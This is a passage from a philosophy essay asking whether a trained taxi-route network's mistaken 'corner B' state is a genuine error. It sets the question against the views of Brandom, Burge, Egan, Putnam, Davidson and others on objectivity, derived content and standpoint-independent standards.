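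The result supports a standard of error that is independent of what any interpreter or community accepts. But Reinikainen objects that it shows only that being correct differs from being what people claim, and leaves open what determines correctness. He contrasts greeting gestures, which a whole community can't get wrong, with norms whose correct application depends partly on objects in the world. In his view, Brandom needs a further thesis, that objects, like thoughts, have a conceptual structure, and Brandom's main book, *Making It Explicit*, gives no independent argument for it.

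Brandom accepts facts that don't depend on us. In his reply to Jürgen Habermas, he says that there were facts before anyone made claims, including the fact that nobody was making any. He holds only that we can't understand what a fact is without understanding the practice of making claims. If he is right, the moves alone can determine that the taxi is at A, but we still need that practice to explain what it means to hold a claim answerable to that fact. The network takes no part in the practice because it neither gives reasons nor asks for them. On his account, it therefore applies no concepts, and any standard we apply to its states comes from our own practice.

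### Accuracy without a grasp of accuracy

Tyler Burge thinks, against philosophers like Davidson, that an animal's perceptual state can be accurate or inaccurate even if the animal can't think about accuracy, other minds or the difference between appearance and reality. He looks instead for perceptual constancies. For example, a visual system may register a surface as the same color in sunlight and in shade, although the light reaching the eye is very different. A state that merely reacted to the light would change when the light changed.

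In *Animals and Objectivity*, McLear distinguishes several senses in which a representation can be objective, which helps clarify the disagreement. A state may be objective in that it has accuracy conditions, or in that being in the state isn't enough to make it accurate. The most demanding sense requires the subject to be able to state a condition that the representation meets, and to know that it meets it. McLear is writing about Kant, who thought that animals are acquainted with objects but lack reason and understanding. Such animals couldn't meet the most demanding standard, but McLear argues that their states could still be objective in less demanding senses.

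The B state could likewise have an accuracy condition that the network doesn't grasp. Beckmann and colleagues' results even include something like a constancy, since the activations identified the same corner at the end of different routes. But the network receives symbols, not light from a street, so this may not count as perception in Burge's sense.

McLear also describes a kind of objectivity that the B state lacks. What "here" and "now" represent depends on who uses them and when. What the B state represents also depends on when it occurs if it represents the taxi as being at B now, because the same activity concerns different moments on different rides. In this sense its accuracy condition involves a standpoint, but the state can still be wrong, just as a lost driver is wrong when she says "I am at B now".

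Burge's position supports a standard of error that is independent of what a system can check and of what interpreters accept, but not of categories, since a creature's perceptual system limits which features it can represent. The hardest question for this position is when a state counts as a representation rather than a mere reaction. McLear quotes Gareth Evans's example of someone who says "warm now" in response to changes in her own sensations, and who might say almost the same words about a change in the room. Similarly, an animal's states could vary with its surroundings closely enough to explain its behavior without being about those surroundings. Burge has to rely on the perceptual constancies to distinguish such states from representations.

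### Content as an aid to explanation

Egan takes nearly the opposite view of content. She thinks a computational theory explains a mechanism by specifying the mathematical function it computes. On her view, descriptions such as "edge" or "corner B" are a gloss that researchers add to connect the mechanism with the ability they want to explain. The taxi's location still doesn't depend on us, but the state is about a corner partly because we are interested in navigation.

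Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* gives examples of how such descriptions help. Someone who finds a computer on a beach may treat its electrical signals as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates. She can then use what she knows about logic to work out how the parts affect one another. Similarly, researchers studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships, model a pin that moves in a slot in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion. Richmond thinks this helps them understand the device whether or not the pin and slot really represent anything.

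If content is there to help with explanations, we should expect researchers to talk about error only when that helps too. Many neuroscientists seem to do without it. In the podcast episode *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Luis Favela and Edouard Machery discuss their survey of about 800 philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and other cognitive scientists. Respondents read about brain activity that occurs when people see things such as faces, and rated how well various descriptions fitted it. Machery reports that neuroscientists were extremely unwilling to say that brain activity misrepresents something, even when activity that usually occurs in response to faces occurs because someone sees a house. He concludes that they don't distinguish maps, which can be wrong, from natural signs such as smoke, which indicates fire but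 can't misrepresent it. Rosa Cao, another guest, doesn't accept this interpretation of the survey.

The idea of error does help us predict the taxi network's behavior. If we say that the network has mistaken corner A for corner B, we can predict that its illegal turns will be turns that are legal at B, as they were when Beckmann and colleagues inserted a wrong corner.

Egan's view doesn't let researchers describe the B state however they like. Our interests may determine which abilities we try to explain, but not which descriptions explain them. Someone interested only in exits could say that the B state represents a set of available turns, but the results of the position edits are evidence against that description, whatever the researcher's interests.

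### The absolute conception and internal realism

None of these positions requires a description of the world that is independent of every standpoint. Bernard Williams defended something close to one in his 1978 book on Descartes. He argued that if two people both have knowledge but describe things differently, there must be one reality that both descriptions are about, and we should be able to form some idea of it. He called this the absolute conception of the world. It would contain what is there anyway, in terms that investigators could reach even if their senses and interests were very different from ours, and it would explain how each investigator's partial view arises. It would probably include mass but not color as we see it.

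The absolute conception still uses concepts, but it aims to be independent of every local set of categories. Hilary Putnam objected that it has no room for the relation between a representation and what it represents. On this objection, a complete physical description of the taxi case would include the streets, the moves and every activation, but would leave out the fact that the B state is about corner B and should be inactive at A. How strong the objection is depends on whether facts about function or structure can explain content. If Millikan or Cummins is right, the physical description already includes everything that makes the state a mistake.

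Putnam's alternative in the 1980s was internal realism. He held that the question of which objects exist makes sense only within some conceptual scheme, and that a claim is true if we would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions. In one of his examples, a world contains three individuals. A logician who counts only the individuals finds three objects, while one who also counts every combination of them finds 2³ − 1 = 7. Putnam thinks neither has miscounted. A junction divided by a traffic island could similarly count as one corner or two. A network with a single state for it would then have a complete map if the junction is one corner and an incomplete map if it is two.

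Davidson rejects internal realism because it makes truth relative to a scheme, an idea he finds unintelligible. In his view, two people can disagree about whether an utterance is true only if they disagree about the world or about what the utterance means. The two logicians mean different things by "object", so "there are three" and "there are seven" can both be true without being true relative to anything. He compares different ways of interpreting a speaker to different temperature scales, which don't make temperature any less objective.

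This reply seems right about the logicians, and it preserves Putnam's useful point that someone has to decide what counts as an object before anyone can count. The other part of internal realism has a more serious problem. If the record of a ride is lost, perhaps nobody could ever be justified in saying where the taxi was after its tenth move, but it was still at some particular corner.

### Is the network wrong only by our standard?

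A printed encyclopedia that gives Sydney as Australia's capital is wrong, but only because people write and read it as a set of statements about the world. Philosophers call such content derived, and they call content original if it doesn't come from anyone's interpretation. According to a common objection, networks are like encyclopedias, so when we find a mistake in a network, we are the ones supplying the standard.

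Changing the labels is one way to test this. If English speakers exchanged the names "Sydney" and "Canberra", the encyclopedia's sentence would become true with no change to its wording. But the network's error doesn't depend on the researchers' labels, because it would still make the same illegal turn at the same corner if they exchanged their labels for the A and B directions.

The Antikythera mechanism shows that passing this test isn't enough. If its maker had put the pin in the wrong place, the device would have given the wrong position for the moon, whatever anyone called its parts. But this would have been a mistake only because people wanted to know where the moon was, which gave the gears their only purpose.

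A trained network differs from the mechanism because nobody designed its corner states, which formed during training because they lowered the loss. People did choose the loss and generate the rides, but that doesn't seem enough to make the standard theirs, as a critic may say it does. A standard can originate in someone's purposes without remaining theirs. For example, people breed and train sheepdogs for human purposes, but when a dog takes a goat for a sheep, the mistake is the dog's.

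For an error to be the network's own, the state's content and target would have to depend on how the state formed and what it does in the network, so that they would stay the same if every researcher lost interest. The state would also have to exist because it matched its target, not because it matched people's opinions about the target. The horse state with mislabeled cows does badly on the second condition, because the labelers' opinions shaped it directly. The corner states do better, because a program generated the random routes from a street map and nobody gave an opinion about where the taxi was at each step.

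The hardest condition to meet is that the failure must count as a failure regardless of what we want. If a function acquired in training is enough, the taxi network meets this condition. If the failure has to matter to the system in some way, as Bickhard's account suggests, the network doesn't meet it, because an illegal turn has no consequences for the network. A robot would meet the condition much more clearly if it ran out of power whenever its map showed its charger in the wrong place, and changed the map as a result.

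A still more demanding standard would require the system to set itself a goal. Davidson describes a speaker who intends her listeners to understand her in a certain way. If they don't, she has failed by her own standard, whether or not she speaks as other people do. Nothing we know about the taxi network corresponds to such an intention. But this is a standard for meaning something by one's words, and applying it to every representation would imply that frogs and rats can't make mistakes either.

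Even if the network's error is derived, it is a real error. The B state may count as a claim about the taxi's location because we treat it as one, just as ink counts as a claim about Australia because readers treat it as one. But we don't decide where the taxi is, and readers don't decide which city is Australia's capital.

### From "not its own verdict" to "no standpoint"

One argument for a standard independent of every standpoint is that, because each standpoint can be corrected from another, there must be a place outside all of them from which to make corrections. This doesn't follow, because every correction could come from another standpoint.

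A better argument is to consider all the standpoints together. The network can be wrong about the taxi, so its verdict isn't the standard. The researchers can be wrong too, perhaps because of the bug in their log, so their verdict isn't the standard either. If every person and machine that will ever consider the ride could agree on B even though the moves led to A, then their combined verdict isn't the standard, and the standard doesn't depend on any standpoint.

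This argument is sound about verdicts, and Brandom's two failed inferences support the same conclusion. But a standard can depend on a standpoint without being anyone's verdict. It may use someone's categories, as the standard for the greenhouse network's "mild" state does, or concern a question that arises only for some systems. Pooling the verdicts doesn't remove this kind of dependence.

The best argument on the other side is that a standard independent of every standpoint, in the broad sense that includes categories and targets, would not count any state as an error. Without categories or targets, there would only be streets, a series of moves and a list of activations. The B direction would be active while the moves led to A, and nothing would make this a mistake.

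Someone who wants a fully independent standard can reply that training fixes the target, and that a training history is a series of events, not a standpoint. If so, no interpreter is needed. But the history fixes a target and categories for that particular network, and a network with a different history could have the same activations without being in error. Whether to call this the network's standpoint may be partly a matter of wording. Either way, the standard is relative to the network, but the network's own assessment doesn't determine whether it has met that standard.
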